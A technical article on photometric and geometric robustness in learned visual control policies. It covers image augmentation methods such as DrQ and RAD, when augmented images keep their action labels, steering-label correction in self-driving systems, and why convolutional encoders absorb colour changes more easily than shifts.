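# Photometric and geometric robustness in visual control policies

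## Visual control policies and the two kinds of image change

A visual control policy is a learned function that maps camera images to actions, such as motor commands or game moves. Engineers train these policies by reinforcement learning, where the policy improves by trial and error against a reward, or by imitation, where it copies recorded demonstrations. Both methods train the policy on a narrow range of images, and the conditions of use will differ. The light may be warmer, for example, or someone may have knocked the camera. Robustness is the ability to keep performing under such changes. Researchers commonly sort them into photometric changes, which alter colours or brightness but not the position of things in the image, and geometric changes, such as a shift or a rotation, which alter position but not colour.

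A policy can be much more robust to one kind of image change than to the other. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested several variants of one learning agent on six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and swinging a pole upright on a cart. One variant averaged 655 out of a possible 1,000 points per episode on rotated or shifted pictures, but only 432 on pictures with new colours or a video playing in the background. Another variant, which followed an older method called SVEA, averaged 232 on the rotated and shifted pictures and 527 on the others. Both variants had trained on the same mixture of altered pictures, but they differed in which part of the learning algorithm received them.

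Real robots also fail in this way. In *ReShoot* (2026), a robot policy trained only on recorded demonstrations failed all 40 trials across four tasks when the objects had new colours.

### From hidden state to action

A visual control policy acts on images and never directly observes the underlying state s. For a simulated walker, s consists of joint angles, velocities and similar quantities; for a robot arm, it also includes the positions of the objects. An observation function, often written Ω, turns the state into an image o. In a simulator, Ω is the rendering program with its textures, lights and virtual camera. On a real robot, it is the physical camera and everything in the room that affects the picture. A single image doesn't show velocities, so Almuzairee and colleagues, like much of the field, stack the three latest frames, each 84 by 84 pixels.

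An encoder f compresses the stack into a short vector of features, z = f(o). In this line of research the encoder is usually a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of the image. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022) describes a typical one with four layers of 3-by-3 filters and 32 output channels per layer. Two other networks take the features as input. The actor π chooses an action a, and the critic Q(z, a) estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a now and follows the actor's choices afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in this total by a discount factor γ, often 0.99.

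The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a large memory of transitions (o, a, r, o′): the image, the action, the reward r and the next image. Training draws random batches from this buffer. Nobody knows the true future reward, though, so the critic has to learn partly from its own estimates. For each transition the algorithm computes a temporal-difference target,

y = r + γ Q̄(f(o′), a′),

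where a′ is the actor's choice for the next image, and then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between Q(f(o), a) and y. If the reward is 1 and the estimate for the next step is 50, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The bar over Q marks a second copy of the critic, the target network, whose weights θ̄ trail behind the current weights θ. After an update the algorithm sets

θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ,

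with τ around 0.01. Without this lag the target would jump with every correction to the critic. The actor learns by moving its actions towards those that the critic rates higher. In the usual arrangement only the critic's error changes the encoder; the actor uses the same features but does not shape them. Imitation learning, in its simplest form, dispenses with critic, target and reward, and fits the encoder and actor directly to the demonstrator's actions.

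A visual shift changes the observation function, Ω, while the dynamics and the reward stay fixed. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) write this as a family of decision problems that share states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards and differ only in Ω. They define the visual generalization gap as the difference in average reward between the training Ω and a new one. A heavier object or a slippery floor changes the dynamics, so it is not a visual shift, even if it also looks different.

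A theorem makes the definition easier to think with. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, consider a policy that reacts only to its current observation. For each hidden state they average the policy's choices over the images which that state can produce:

π_Ω(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) Ω(do | s).

This yields a policy over states. They prove that running it in the underlying problem gives exactly the same distribution of behaviour, and hence the same reward, as running the original policy on images. Changing the wallpaper is therefore equivalent to changing the state policy while the world stays the same, and any loss of reward comes from how the policy responds to the image.

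Deciding what belongs to the unchanged world takes some judgement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides the information behind an image into the state and a context of properties irrelevant to the task. In its driving example, the context includes the style of the buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking beside the road. Treating the style of the buildings as context is safe, but treating the number of pedestrians that way seems less safe, since a careful driver slows down for them.

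### The two families on a small grid

Write x(u) for the value of the image at pixel position u: one number in a grey image, three in a colour image. A photometric change alters each value in place,

x′(u) = h(x(u)),

with a single function h for the whole picture. A geometric change keeps the values and moves them,

x′(u) = x(T⁻¹u),

where T is the movement, say "one column to the right". The inverse appears because the formula fills in the new image pixel by pixel. To find what belongs at u, one looks back to the place it came from.

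```
original      brightness     rotated 90°    shifted one
              doubled        clockwise      column right

10 20 30       20  40  60    70 40 10        ? 10 20
40 50 60       80 100 120    80 50 20        ? 40 50
70 80 90      140 160 180    90 60 30        ? 70 80
```

Doubling changes all nine pixel values but leaves the darkest pixel at the top left and the brightest at the bottom right. Rotation moves the values without changing them. More generally, a photometric change keeps equal pixels equal, and a purely geometric change preserves the sorted list of values. The two operations also commute, since doubling and then rotating gives the same grid as rotating and then doubling.

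Most geometric changes to a digital image are only approximately geometric. In the shifted grid, the values 30, 60 and 90 have left the frame, and the formula can't fill in the question marks because their source positions lie outside the image. If the image moves by half a pixel, the value between 10 and 20 has to be interpolated, which gives 15, a number that wasn't in the original. Rotation by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees causes both problems.

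Almuzairee and colleagues instead define a photometric transformation in words, as one that alters colour and lighting but preserves the spatial arrangement of the pixels. A geometric transformation, in their definition, alters the spatial arrangement but preserves colour and lighting. These definitions are looser than the ones using h and T, and some of the most popular augmentations satisfy only the verbal definitions.

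### The standard augmentations

Augmentation means randomly altering training images to try to make the policy tolerate such alterations. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared ten kinds, and most of the common ones today come from that list or resemble something on it.

| Augmentation | Operation | Usual family | Fit with the strict formula |
|---|---|---|---|
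| Random shift | Pad the border, then cut a window of the original size at a random offset | Geometric | Yes, except at the border |
| Random crop | Cut a random window from a larger image | Geometric | Yes; real pixels fill the edges |
| Rotation | Turn the image by a random angle | Geometric | Exact only for multiples of 90° |
| Colour jitter | Add noise to hue, saturation and brightness | Photometric | Yes, if every pixel gets the same noise |
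| Greyscale, channel shuffle | Remove the colour, or swap red, green and blue | Photometric | Yes |
| Random convolution | Pass the image through a randomly drawn filter | Photometric | No; it mixes neighbouring pixels |
| Random overlay | Blend the image with an unrelated picture | Photometric | No; the effect depends on position |
| Cutout | Cover a small patch with black or a random colour | Unsettled | No; it destroys values |

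When the agent receives stacked frames, each of these alterations should be applied identically to every frame in a stack. *CURL* (2020), for instance, crops an 84-by-84 window from a 100-by-100 image at the same coordinates in each frame. If the offset varied between frames, a stationary object would appear to jump around, and the velocity information the stack is meant to provide would be lost.

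Random overlay computes

x′(u) = (1 − α)x(u) + αz(u),

where z is a picture from an unrelated collection. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) draws z from 1.8 million varied scenes, and Almuzairee and colleagues set α to 0.5. Take two pixels of value 50 and an overlay that has 200 at one position and 0 at the other. The blend gives 125 and 25. Equal pixels have become unequal, so no single h can describe the change.

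Random convolution departs from the formula in another way, because each new pixel is a randomly weighted sum of a small neighbourhood. The result usually looks like an odd recolouring with altered texture. But one possible 3-by-3 filter copies each pixel's left neighbour, which shifts the whole image one pixel to the right. Almuzairee and colleagues give convolution and overlay as their examples of photometric transformations. Both fit their wording, because objects stay where they were to within the width of a filter. Their wording is also more useful for control than the formula, because control depends on whether the things the policy must locate have moved.

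Augmentations differ in size as well as kind. A weak augmentation is a shift of a few pixels that stabilises learning, while a strong one is a large alteration meant to improve robustness. *Dream to Generalize* similarly distinguishes "soft" random shift from "hard" random overlay. Almuzairee and colleagues allow strong shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 180 degrees. For historical reasons, they count an image with only the weak shift as unaugmented.

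### Why a shift of a few pixels became the default

In April 2020 two groups independently reported that small movements of the image greatly improved reinforcement learning from pixels. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) first trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm of the kind described above, on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to control. They tried encoders with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters and found that larger encoders performed worse. They attributed this to overfitting, which is plausible with only 10,000 to 100,000 training transitions.

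Their remedy was to pad each 84-by-84 image with four pixels on every side, by repeating the border, and then to cut out a random 84-by-84 window. This moves the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, and the algorithm draws a new offset whenever an image comes out of the replay buffer. The gap between large and small encoders closed and scores rose. The full method, DrQ, goes a step further and averages over shifted copies. With K copies of the next image, the target becomes

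y = r + γ (1/K) Σₖ Q̄(f(shiftₖ(o′)), a′ₖ),

and a similar average runs over copies of the current image; Kostrikov and colleagues used two of each. They had examined other transformations too, and chose shifts as a good balance between simplicity and performance.

RAD, a method from Laskin and colleagues, changes only the images, not the algorithm. After 500,000 steps on the walking task, soft actor-critic from pixels scored 42 without RAD and 918 with it. They tried six augmentations on this task, singly and in pairs, and random crop alone performed best by a wide margin. A crop both hides a strip along the border and moves the picture, so they tested the two effects separately. The gain came mostly from the movement. In some tasks, room for two extra pixels of movement was enough.

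Shifting images by two pixels can hardly prepare a robot for a displaced camera, which suggests that the shifts help for some other reason. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) found that they help the training process. The camera in these simulated tasks keeps a fixed position relative to the agent, so tolerance of shifts has no obvious use. When they trained a DrQ-style agent to run and turned the shifts off after 500,000 steps, its performance, if anything, rose slightly.

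In a second experiment, Cetin and colleagues collected 15,000 transitions from random behaviour, trained a critic on that fixed set, and then trained an actor against the critic. The resulting policy earned 86.5 points when the critic was trained with random shifts and 9.2 when it was trained without them. Yet the critic trained without shifts had the lower final loss, 0.0021 against 0.021, because it had fitted noise in its targets. Early targets come largely from a randomly initialised network, particularly where rewards are rare, and a flexible convolutional encoder can use fine pixel patterns to reproduce them. Random shifts make this harder by smoothing the error signal across neighbouring positions. The detailed analysis relies heavily on the one running task, but a broader test supported the explanation. A method that smooths the encoder's gradients directly, without augmentation,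 beat earlier methods on both the DeepMind Control Suite and a set of Atari games.

The default shift does little to protect against changed images. In tests by Almuzairee and colleagues, an agent with only this weak shift scored 36 on the walking task under the harder of two shift settings, although it still reached 676 on a ball-in-cup catching task. The shift does not help much with colours either, as Laskin and colleagues found in 2020. They trained agents on a platform game with half of its visual themes and tested them on the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all improved the results more than random crop did.

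The default has nonetheless lasted, because almost any task benefits from stable learning. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), which introduced the successor DrQ-v2, kept the same four-pixel recipe. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an application to a laboratory instrument, still describes random shifts as the most common augmentation and finds that they help both of the algorithms it compares. There are exceptions. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) settled on greyscale and channel shuffling after preliminary trials. In the platform game of *KAGE-Bench*, an agent with crop-and-resize augmentation never learned the task, whereas the same algorithm with coloured cutout did. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the loss of exact screen positions, which the agent needs to time its jumps. Three other methods also failed, but they use a different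 class of learning algorithm as well, so the comparison between the two augmentations on the same algorithm is better evidence.

Strong augmentation never became a default in the same way. Hansen, Su and Wang, who developed SVEA, note that heavy augmentation often makes learning less data-efficient and can make it diverge, which they attribute to high variance in the targets.

### Cases that strain the division

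Sensor noise adds a different random amount to every pixel, x′(u) = x(u) + ε(u). It is photometric under the verbal definition because nothing moves, but it doesn't fit the strict formula because equal pixels become unequal. Ma and colleagues give noise injection, image mixing and random erasing their own headings, separate from geometric and photometric transformations. Cherepanov and colleagues instead group Gaussian noise with brightness, contrast and hue under "filters". The same group includes vignetting, which darkens the picture towards its edges and is photometric with an h that varies by position, and pixelation, which merges blocks of pixels and discards fine spatial detail.

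Blur is in the same category as pixelation. It spreads each pixel's value over its neighbours, which makes edges harder to locate exactly but leaves objects in the same place. Mild blur is only a photometric nuisance to a policy that needs to know roughly where a cup stands, but it removes spatial information that a policy needs to thread a needle.

A video playing in the background is harder to classify as photometric or geometric, because the new background values bear no relation to the old ones and shapes move about in the image. Almuzairee and colleagues count it as photometric. The argument for doing so is that the robot stays in the same place in the image, but that is a judgement about the scene and requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot. The photometric category also includes changes with very different effects. On the walking task, their full method, SADA, scored 825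 in the harder recolouring test and 799 in the harder rotation test, but 270 with the harder video backgrounds. A single photometric score for that task would combine near-complete success with failure.

Moving shadows raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A shadow multiplies the brightness of the pixels it covers, which is photometric in any one frame. Over several frames its edge travels, and an agent that infers velocity from stacked frames may respond to the edge as it would to a moving object. Cherepanov and colleagues keep their lighting changes in a group called "effects", separate from the filters. (Their "layout" group, despite its name, consists of one change of colour from cyan to red.)

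Occlusion is neither a photometric nor a geometric change. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test that masks a random quarter of each image. The remaining pixels keep their colours and positions, but the information in the masked part is lost.

Even a plain shift slightly changes an image's content, because it leaves an empty strip at the border that has to be filled. Kostrikov and colleagues fill the strip by repeating edge pixels. The "translate" augmentation of Laskin and colleagues places the image inside a larger frame of zeros, which adds black margins that no training scene contained. Cropping from a larger image avoids invented pixels but requires rendering the larger image. The default shift has a minor effect, since even its maximum of four pixels horizontally and vertically leaves only about 9 per cent of an 84-by-84 image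 to fill. A shift of 16 pixels in both directions raises the share to 34 per cent, and a 45-degree rotation leaves about 17 per cent of the image empty, in the corners. A low score under a strong shift may therefore reflect lost or unfamiliar content as well as displacement.

Papers differ most in how they classify camera movement. When a camera moves sideways through a room, near objects cross the image faster than far ones, so no single T describes the change. *VIGOR* (2026) groups camera translations with lighting, colour and background as "appearance-based" changes, and reserves "geometric" for camera rotations. The formulas don't support that distinction, since both movements relocate pixels. A claim of robustness to appearance changes may therefore cover a moved camera in one paper and only colours and light in another.

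## When the right action stays the same after the image changes

Augmentation alters the images in a stored transition but keeps the recorded action and reward. The network therefore learns as though the same action had the same value in the altered image. Repainting a wall doesn't change that value, but shifting the image of the road ahead usually does, so a car trained on shifted images with the original steering actions would learn to steer wrongly.

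### The assumption in formal terms

Kostrikov and colleagues state the assumption precisely. Let g_ν be an image transformation with random parameters ν, such as the size and direction of a shift. The transformation is "optimality invariant" if it preserves the value of every action:

Q(o, a) = Q(g_ν(o), a) for all images o, actions a and parameters ν.

If the equation holds, the best action for o is also the best action for g_ν(o), so a policy can treat the two images alike without performing worse. Each altered copy also gives another estimate of the same value, so DrQ can average its targets over shifted copies. Imitation learning needs only the weaker condition that the demonstrator would have chosen the same action for both images.

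Training produces no warning when the equation fails. Suppose the target for an action is 50, but the altered image looks like a situation in which that action is worth 20. Training moves the critic's estimate for that image towards 50. If the replay buffer also contains the real situation, with its target of 20, the estimate settles between the two values and is wrong for both situations.

The practice of augmenting images comes from object recognition, where a cat turned upside down is still a cat. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that in many control tasks the reward would not stay the same under such a change. They compared shifts with cutout, flips, rotations of up to five degrees and changes of intensity, but measured only how well agents learned, so the comparison can't separate the harm from false labels from the other effects of each augmentation.

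The alternative to keeping the action is to change it along with the image. A policy is invariant to a transformation g if

π(g(o)) = π(o),

and equivariant if

π(g(o)) = ρ_g(π(o)),

where ρ_g is a matching transformation of the action, such as reversing its sign. Invariance is the special case in which ρ_g does nothing. Sharma, Kuwajerwala and Shkurti (2021), in *Augmenting Imitation Experience via Equivariant Representations*, write the same relation for image features: the features of a transformed image should be a predictable function of the features of the original.

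How the action should respond to an altered image depends on what the alteration represents. If only the camera has changed, the hidden state and the right action stay the same, but if the world has changed, the right action may differ. The pixels alone do not always show which has changed. A workable test is whether the training camera could have produced the altered image, or one very like it, from a different state that calls for a different action. If so, an invariant policy must get one of the two states wrong.

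### Colour changes, and colours that carry meaning

Photometric changes usually leave the right action unchanged, because the force that balances a pole doesn't depend on the colour of the wall behind it. A policy may still fail under them. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-steering car that NVIDIA prepared for a demonstration in Las Vegas during an unusually rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when the organisers changed the fencing and banners, it failed to stay in its lane. The team fixed both problems by retraining on site with data from the new conditions. The correct steering was the same in sun and rain, so a policy that ignored the difference could have steered correctly in both.

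Colour changes are an exception when the right action depends on colour. A robot may be told to pick up the red block and leave the blue one. A hue shift of 240 degrees turns pure red into pure blue, so the target now looks blue and the recorded action trains the robot to grasp the wrong block. Converting the image to greyscale does less damage because it only removes the colour information. A traffic light is less clear-cut, because the position of the lit lamp still distinguishes stop from go after the colours change.

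Whether the right action stays the same after a change in tone depends partly on the demonstrations. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) altered the tone of their training images. This was safe because their human drivers ignored traffic lights and stop signs. If the drivers had obeyed them, the same augmentation would have made it harder for the policy to learn to do so.

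### Four cases of geometric change

When the image of a simulated two-legged walker is rotated by 30 degrees, the correct joint torques stay the same. The angle between thigh and shin is unchanged, and so is the angle between torso and ground, because the ground rotates too. The training camera never shows a sloping floor, so no other state produces this image. A policy that computes balance from the angle between the torso and the edge of the image will still respond as if the walker were falling. The SADA agent of Almuzairee and colleagues walked well under rotation, so a policy can evidently learn to use the ground as its reference instead.

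A mirrored cart-pole is different. The state consists of the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ and their two velocities, and the action is a horizontal force u on the cart. Mirroring the scene reverses the sign of all four state variables. The physics has no preferred side, so if the reward has none either,

Q(x, ẋ, θ, θ̇, u) = Q(−x, −ẋ, −θ, −θ̇, −u),

and the best force must change sign. The mirrored picture of a pole leaning right is just what the training camera shows when the pole leans left (assuming a symmetrical background). Keeping the old label is therefore an error with a calculable cost. Let the correct force be +0.6 for a certain lean to the right and −0.6 for the same lean to the left, with both equally common in the data. An imitation learner that flips images with probability p, and minimises squared error, will answer the left-leaning picture with

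−0.6(1 − p) + 0.6p = −0.6(1 − 2p).

The response weakens to −0.48 at p = 0.1, the flip rate Kostrikov and colleagues used in their comparison. At p = 0.5, the response vanishes and the pole falls. But if the training program reverses the force whenever it flips the image, each demonstration also yields a correct mirrored one.

If the camera does not follow the cart in a cart-pole task, shifting the image sideways can make the cart appear to have moved along its rail. If the image is 84 pixels wide and covers 3.4 metres of rail, each pixel covers about 4 centimetres. A 4-pixel shift then looks like a cart displacement of about 16 centimetres, and a 16-pixel shift looks like one of about 65 centimetres. The right force depends on the cart's position when the reward favours staying near the centre or the rail has an end. A policy can distinguish a moved camera from a moved cart only if something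 fixed, such as the end of the rail or a pattern on the floor, is in view.

Even so, small shifts seem to do little harm here. After 500,000 steps on the pole swing-up task, DrQ with its four-pixel shifts scored 868, while an agent that received the true state instead of images scored 870. This is probably because a shift doesn't change the pole's angle, which matters most. The errors in position also tend to cancel, because shifts to the left and right are equally common. If the correct force varies roughly in proportion to the cart's position, the average label for a given picture is still about right. Errors from flips don't cancel in this way, because they all pull the label towards zero.

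The last case is a car with a camera fixed behind the windscreen. Shifting the image so that the road moves left makes it resemble what the camera would show if the car had turned or drifted right. The car must then steer left. Such images are common in ordinary driving, so a network that learned to ignore the shift would also fail to correct the car when it drifted out of its lane.

### Driving without geometric augmentation

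Codevilla and colleagues trained a network to steer, accelerate and brake from a camera image and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". During training, they randomly changed the images' contrast, brightness and tone, added blur and two kinds of noise, and blanked out small rectangles. They left out translation and rotation because "control commands are not invariant to these transformations".

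The augmentations they did use proved essential. They trained on two hours of human driving in one simulated town, then tested on 50 routes there and 50 in an unfamiliar town. In the training town, the full method completed 88 per cent of routes, compared with 80 per cent without augmentation. In the unfamiliar town, it completed 64 per cent, and the version without augmentation completed none. They also built a one-fifth-scale truck, which needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run with augmentation and 39 without it, though they ran the unaugmented version only once to avoid breaking the truck. These comparisons show the value of photometric augmentation when the right action stays the same, but they do not measure the harm of uncorrected shifts, which the team ruled out by argument and never tested.

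### Correcting the label

Geometric augmentation is valid if the label changes with the image. ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's 1989 road-following network, was already trained this way. Its training images were transformed to show the road as if the vehicle had drifted off centre, and each was paired with a steering angle that would bring it back. Without such examples, the training data would contain only good driving and would not show the network how to recover from its own mistakes.

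*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) gives a full procedure for changing the steering label along with the image. Three cameras behind the windscreen record the road while a person drives, and the system logs the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so the value is zero on a straight road and has opposite signs for left and right turns. For each augmented example, the program draws a random sideways displacement and a random rotation of the car, with a spread twice that measured in human drivers. It warps the image from the nearest camera to approximate the view from the displaced position, then replaces the recorded steering with a command that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. The network trains on the warped image and new command in the same way as on recorded human driving.

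The warp rests on a simplification, that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. For a camera at height h with focal length F, measured in pixels, a ground point at distance Z appears v = Fh/Z pixels below the horizon. If the camera moves sideways by d, the point moves by Fd/Z pixels in the opposite direction. Combining the two gives

displacement in the image = (d/h) v.

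Moving a camera sideways skews the image of the road instead of shifting all of it equally. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and moves half a metre, a patch of road 60 pixels below the horizon moves 20 pixels in the image, a patch 15 pixels below moves 5, and the horizon does not move.

Turning the car has a simpler effect, moving all points in the image sideways by nearly the same number of pixels, whatever their distance. NVIDIA's engineers used this to fix an early network that steered a small wheeled robot along a path for a few tens of metres before drifting off. They suspected that the network had learned to recover from displacement but not from pointing the wrong way, so they added images with all pixels shifted left or right by the same amount, each with a steering correction. The robot could then drive along the path. DrQ shifts pixels in essentially the same way but keeps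 the original action label, because a shift of a few pixels is not supposed to change the right action. The robot's images needed new labels because the shift represented a turn.

A displaced car can return to its lane quickly or slowly, so no single label is correct, and projects have chosen labels in different ways. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) treats images from side cameras as if they came from the centre and aims the car at a point 10 metres ahead. With the side camera 0.95 metres off centre and the car driving straight, the correction is arctan(0.95/10), or 5.4 degrees. Sharma and colleagues add or subtract 0.05 on a steering scale that runs from −1 to 1.

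The choice is easier if the network predicts points on the desired path and a separate controller steers. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes a simulated car with an additional camera, displaced by up to a metre and rotated by up to five degrees. The label is the original path in the moved camera's coordinates. If the camera has moved one metre to the right, a point that was 10 metres straight ahead is now 10 metres ahead and one metre to the left. This relabelling is exactly equivariant and requires no choice of recovery time. The relabelled points do not trace a path that an expert would take back to the lane, but the controller returns the car to the lane by steering towards them.

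Label correction improves driving, at least in the small comparisons available. In a driving simulator, Sharma and colleagues trained one policy on the centre camera alone and another on three cameras with corrected steering. The centre-camera policy needed eight interventions and strayed 4.00 metres from its route on average, while the three-camera policy needed four and strayed 2.25 metres. Their own method learns to predict the features that the side cameras would have given and pairs them with the corrected commands, so it requires only the centre camera once the features are trained. It needed five interventions and strayed 2.61 metres.

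Codevilla and colleagues also used side cameras with adjusted steering, but found the resulting policies insufficiently robust. They added 12 minutes of driving in which random disturbances pushed the car off course and the driver brought it back. Without those 12 minutes, success in the unfamiliar town fell from 64 to 22 per cent.

Warping an image also distorts poles, cars and trees, because they do not lie flat on the ground, and the amount of distortion reveals how far the program displaced the image. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues did not consider these distortions a major problem for training. By 2020, Bojarski and colleagues were warning that a network could learn the steering label from the distortions and neglect the road. As a precaution, they randomly chose which of several cameras supplied the original image, so that the same displacement produced different distortions.

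### The platform game where spatial augmentation failed

The failed runs in KAGE-Bench's platform game look like direct evidence that uncorrected geometric augmentation does harm. Cherepanov and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from freshly collected experience, for both the coloured-cutout agent and the crop-and-resize agent. The success rate was 1.00 with coloured cutout in every training configuration they tried, but about 0.01 with cropping and resizing. The other methods that failed, CURL, DrQ and SVEA, also move the image during training. Always running right and jumping succeeds 59 per cent of the time, but its score is very low because the agent loses ten points for each jump. Agents that cannot time a jump may therefore learn to avoid jumping, which would explain why they succeed so much less often than this fixed rule.

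Cherepanov and colleagues' explanation is that exact screen positions are lost. They call this a hypothesis in one place and the cause in another, but it is better described as a hypothesis. Cropping and resizing magnifies the picture by a varying amount, so a gap of 20 pixels no longer corresponds to a fixed distance, and the right moment to jump changes. Some crops also remove the player's character from the picture, and that loss of information would hurt performance regardless of the labels.

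A plain shift, however, moves the character and the cliff together, so the gap between them stays the same. The explanation therefore fits the crop-and-resize agent much better than it fits DrQ. Cherepanov and colleagues also don't report how methods that learn from a replay buffer, such as CURL, DrQ and SVEA, perform in this game without augmentation, and they might fail even then. Running DrQ without its shifts, and PPO with shifts alone, would do much to show whether the shifts cause the failure. For now, the result is a good reason to be cautious about random magnification in one game that depends on precise timing.

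### Teaching a policy which changes matter

Instead of leaving the distinction to whoever picks the augmentations, a training method can build it into the objective. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, do this for vision-language-action models, robot policies built on large pretrained models of images and text. The simulated robot must put an object on a plate while other objects clutter the table. For each camera image o, the simulator supplies two variants. One, o_keep, removes the clutter and replaces the background but retains the pixels of the robot, the target and the plate. The other, o_alter, moves or turns the target. The method adds two terms to the usual PPO loss:

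L = L_PPO + α D(π(o), π(o_keep)) − β min(c, D(π(o), π(o_alter))).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions over actions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term penalises the policy for responding differently after an irrelevant change, and the second rewards it for responding differently after a relevant one, up to a cap c that keeps training stable. Because o_keep preserves the target's pixels, a red target stays red and the colour problem described above does not arise.

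Peng and colleagues tested the policies with new table textures, lighting, target positions and clutter. Average success rose from 77.9 to 87.0 per cent for the OpenVLA model and from 46.3 to 62.9 per cent for the π0.5 model. Most of π0.5's gain came from the invariance term, which alone raised success to 58.9 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for the sensitivity term alone. The sensitivity term did not help even with new target positions, where success went from 56.5 to 53.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be noise.

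This may be because the sensitivity term in the formula requires a different action without specifying which one, so a gripper that moves away from the displaced object satisfies it as well as one that follows the object. A corrected steering label carries more information, but someone has to work out the correction, which is much harder for an arm grasping an object than for a car returning to its lane. The evidence so far also comes from a single simulated task with perfect outlines of every object.

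In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues made o_keep a view of the same scene from a rotated camera. Both their method and ordinary PPO trained on rotations of up to 20 degrees and did equally well within that range. At 28 degrees, their method succeeded 32.9 per cent of the time and PPO 20.6 per cent. The right action stays the same here because the camera is separate from the arm, so rotating it moves neither the arm nor the object. On a car, where the camera and the vehicle turn together, training the policy to keep the same action would teach it to ignore the car's heading.

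## Why networks absorb colour changes more easily than shifts and rotations

Even when the right action stays the same, a network has to learn to treat the altered image like the original. The usual convolutional encoder learns this more readily for colour changes than for shifts and rotations. Recolouring an image changes the strength of the encoder's responses but mostly leaves them in place. Shifting or rotating the image moves the responses, and the layer that processes them has separate weights for each position.

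### A filter over eight pixels

In one dimension, a convolutional filter with the weights (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. When the filter runs over eight pixels that show a bright bar on a dark background, it produces seven numbers. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the response at the bar's left edge. The next layer multiplies the seven numbers by the weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 and adds up the products. If the output is a force on the bar, it pushes the bar towards the middle.

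```
                   pixels               after filter and ReLU   output
original           1 1 5 5 1 1 1 1      0 4 0 0 0 0 0            0.8
3 added            4 4 8 8 4 4 4 4      0 4 0 0 0 0 0            0.8
doubled            2 2 10 10 2 2 2 2    0 8 0 0 0 0 0            1.6
shifted by two     1 1 1 1 5 5 1 1      0 0 0 4 0 0 0            0
shifted by four    1 1 1 1 1 1 5 5      0 0 0 0 0 4 0           −0.8
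inverted (6 − x)   5 5 1 1 5 5 5 5      0 0 0 4 0 0 0            0
```

Adding 3 to every pixel has no effect here, because the filter's weights sum to zero. Doubling the brightness doubles the response and the output, but the response stays in the second position. Dividing the responses by their sum can undo this doubling for every image, and here it gives 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 at both brightness levels. Many encoders contain a normalisation layer that similarly subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation, which largely cancels a common factor.

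After a shift of two pixels, the response is as strong as before but is multiplied by a weight of 0 instead of 0.2. After a shift of four, the force points the other way. Rescaling can't correct this. The correction depends on how far the picture moved, and a moved picture gives the same seven numbers as a moved bar.

Inversion is a strong photometric change. It turns the bar's left edge into a right edge and vice versa, and the filter's responses become identical to those for the bar shifted by two. A single filter therefore can't distinguish inversion from this shift, although a network with many filters could.

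A filter applied to a colour image has separate weights for red, green and blue. If the three weights are equal, swapping the channels does not change the filter's response. Training on recoloured images can push filters towards equal weights, but this discards colour information.

### Stride, flattening and pooling

A convolution is equivariant to shifts as long as the filter visits every pixel, so when the image moves by one pixel, the map of responses does too. Most encoders skip positions to save computation. With a step, or stride, of two, the filter in the example would visit only the first, third, fifth and seventh positions. It would miss the original edge completely but detect it after a shift of one pixel. Larger filters and several channels make a complete miss unlikely, but the response values still change with small shifts.

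The encoder that Zelezetsky and colleagues used in their platform game has three layers, with strides of 4, 2 and 1, and reduces a 64-by-64 image to a 4-by-4 grid with 64 numbers at each position. Neighbouring grid positions are 8 image pixels apart, so a 4-pixel shift moves an object by half a grid step. The borders also make shifts harder to absorb, because filters can use the padding around an image to detect position.

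Rotation causes more trouble than shifting. A filter that responds to vertical edges barely responds to horizontal ones, so after a quarter turn the edges of an object activate different filters at different positions. *Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) points out that the design of an ordinary convolution does not ensure that its learned filters respond consistently to rotated patterns.

The encoder then usually flattens its grid into one long list of numbers, and the fully connected layer that follows learns a separate weight for each entry. These weights can make up most of the network. In the 15-layer Impala-CNN, a popular encoder for games, the layer after flattening has 84 per cent of the 626,256 parameters, according to *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025).

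Global average pooling is the main alternative. For each channel c of a grid with height H and width W, it keeps only the mean,

g_c = (1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ F_ijc.

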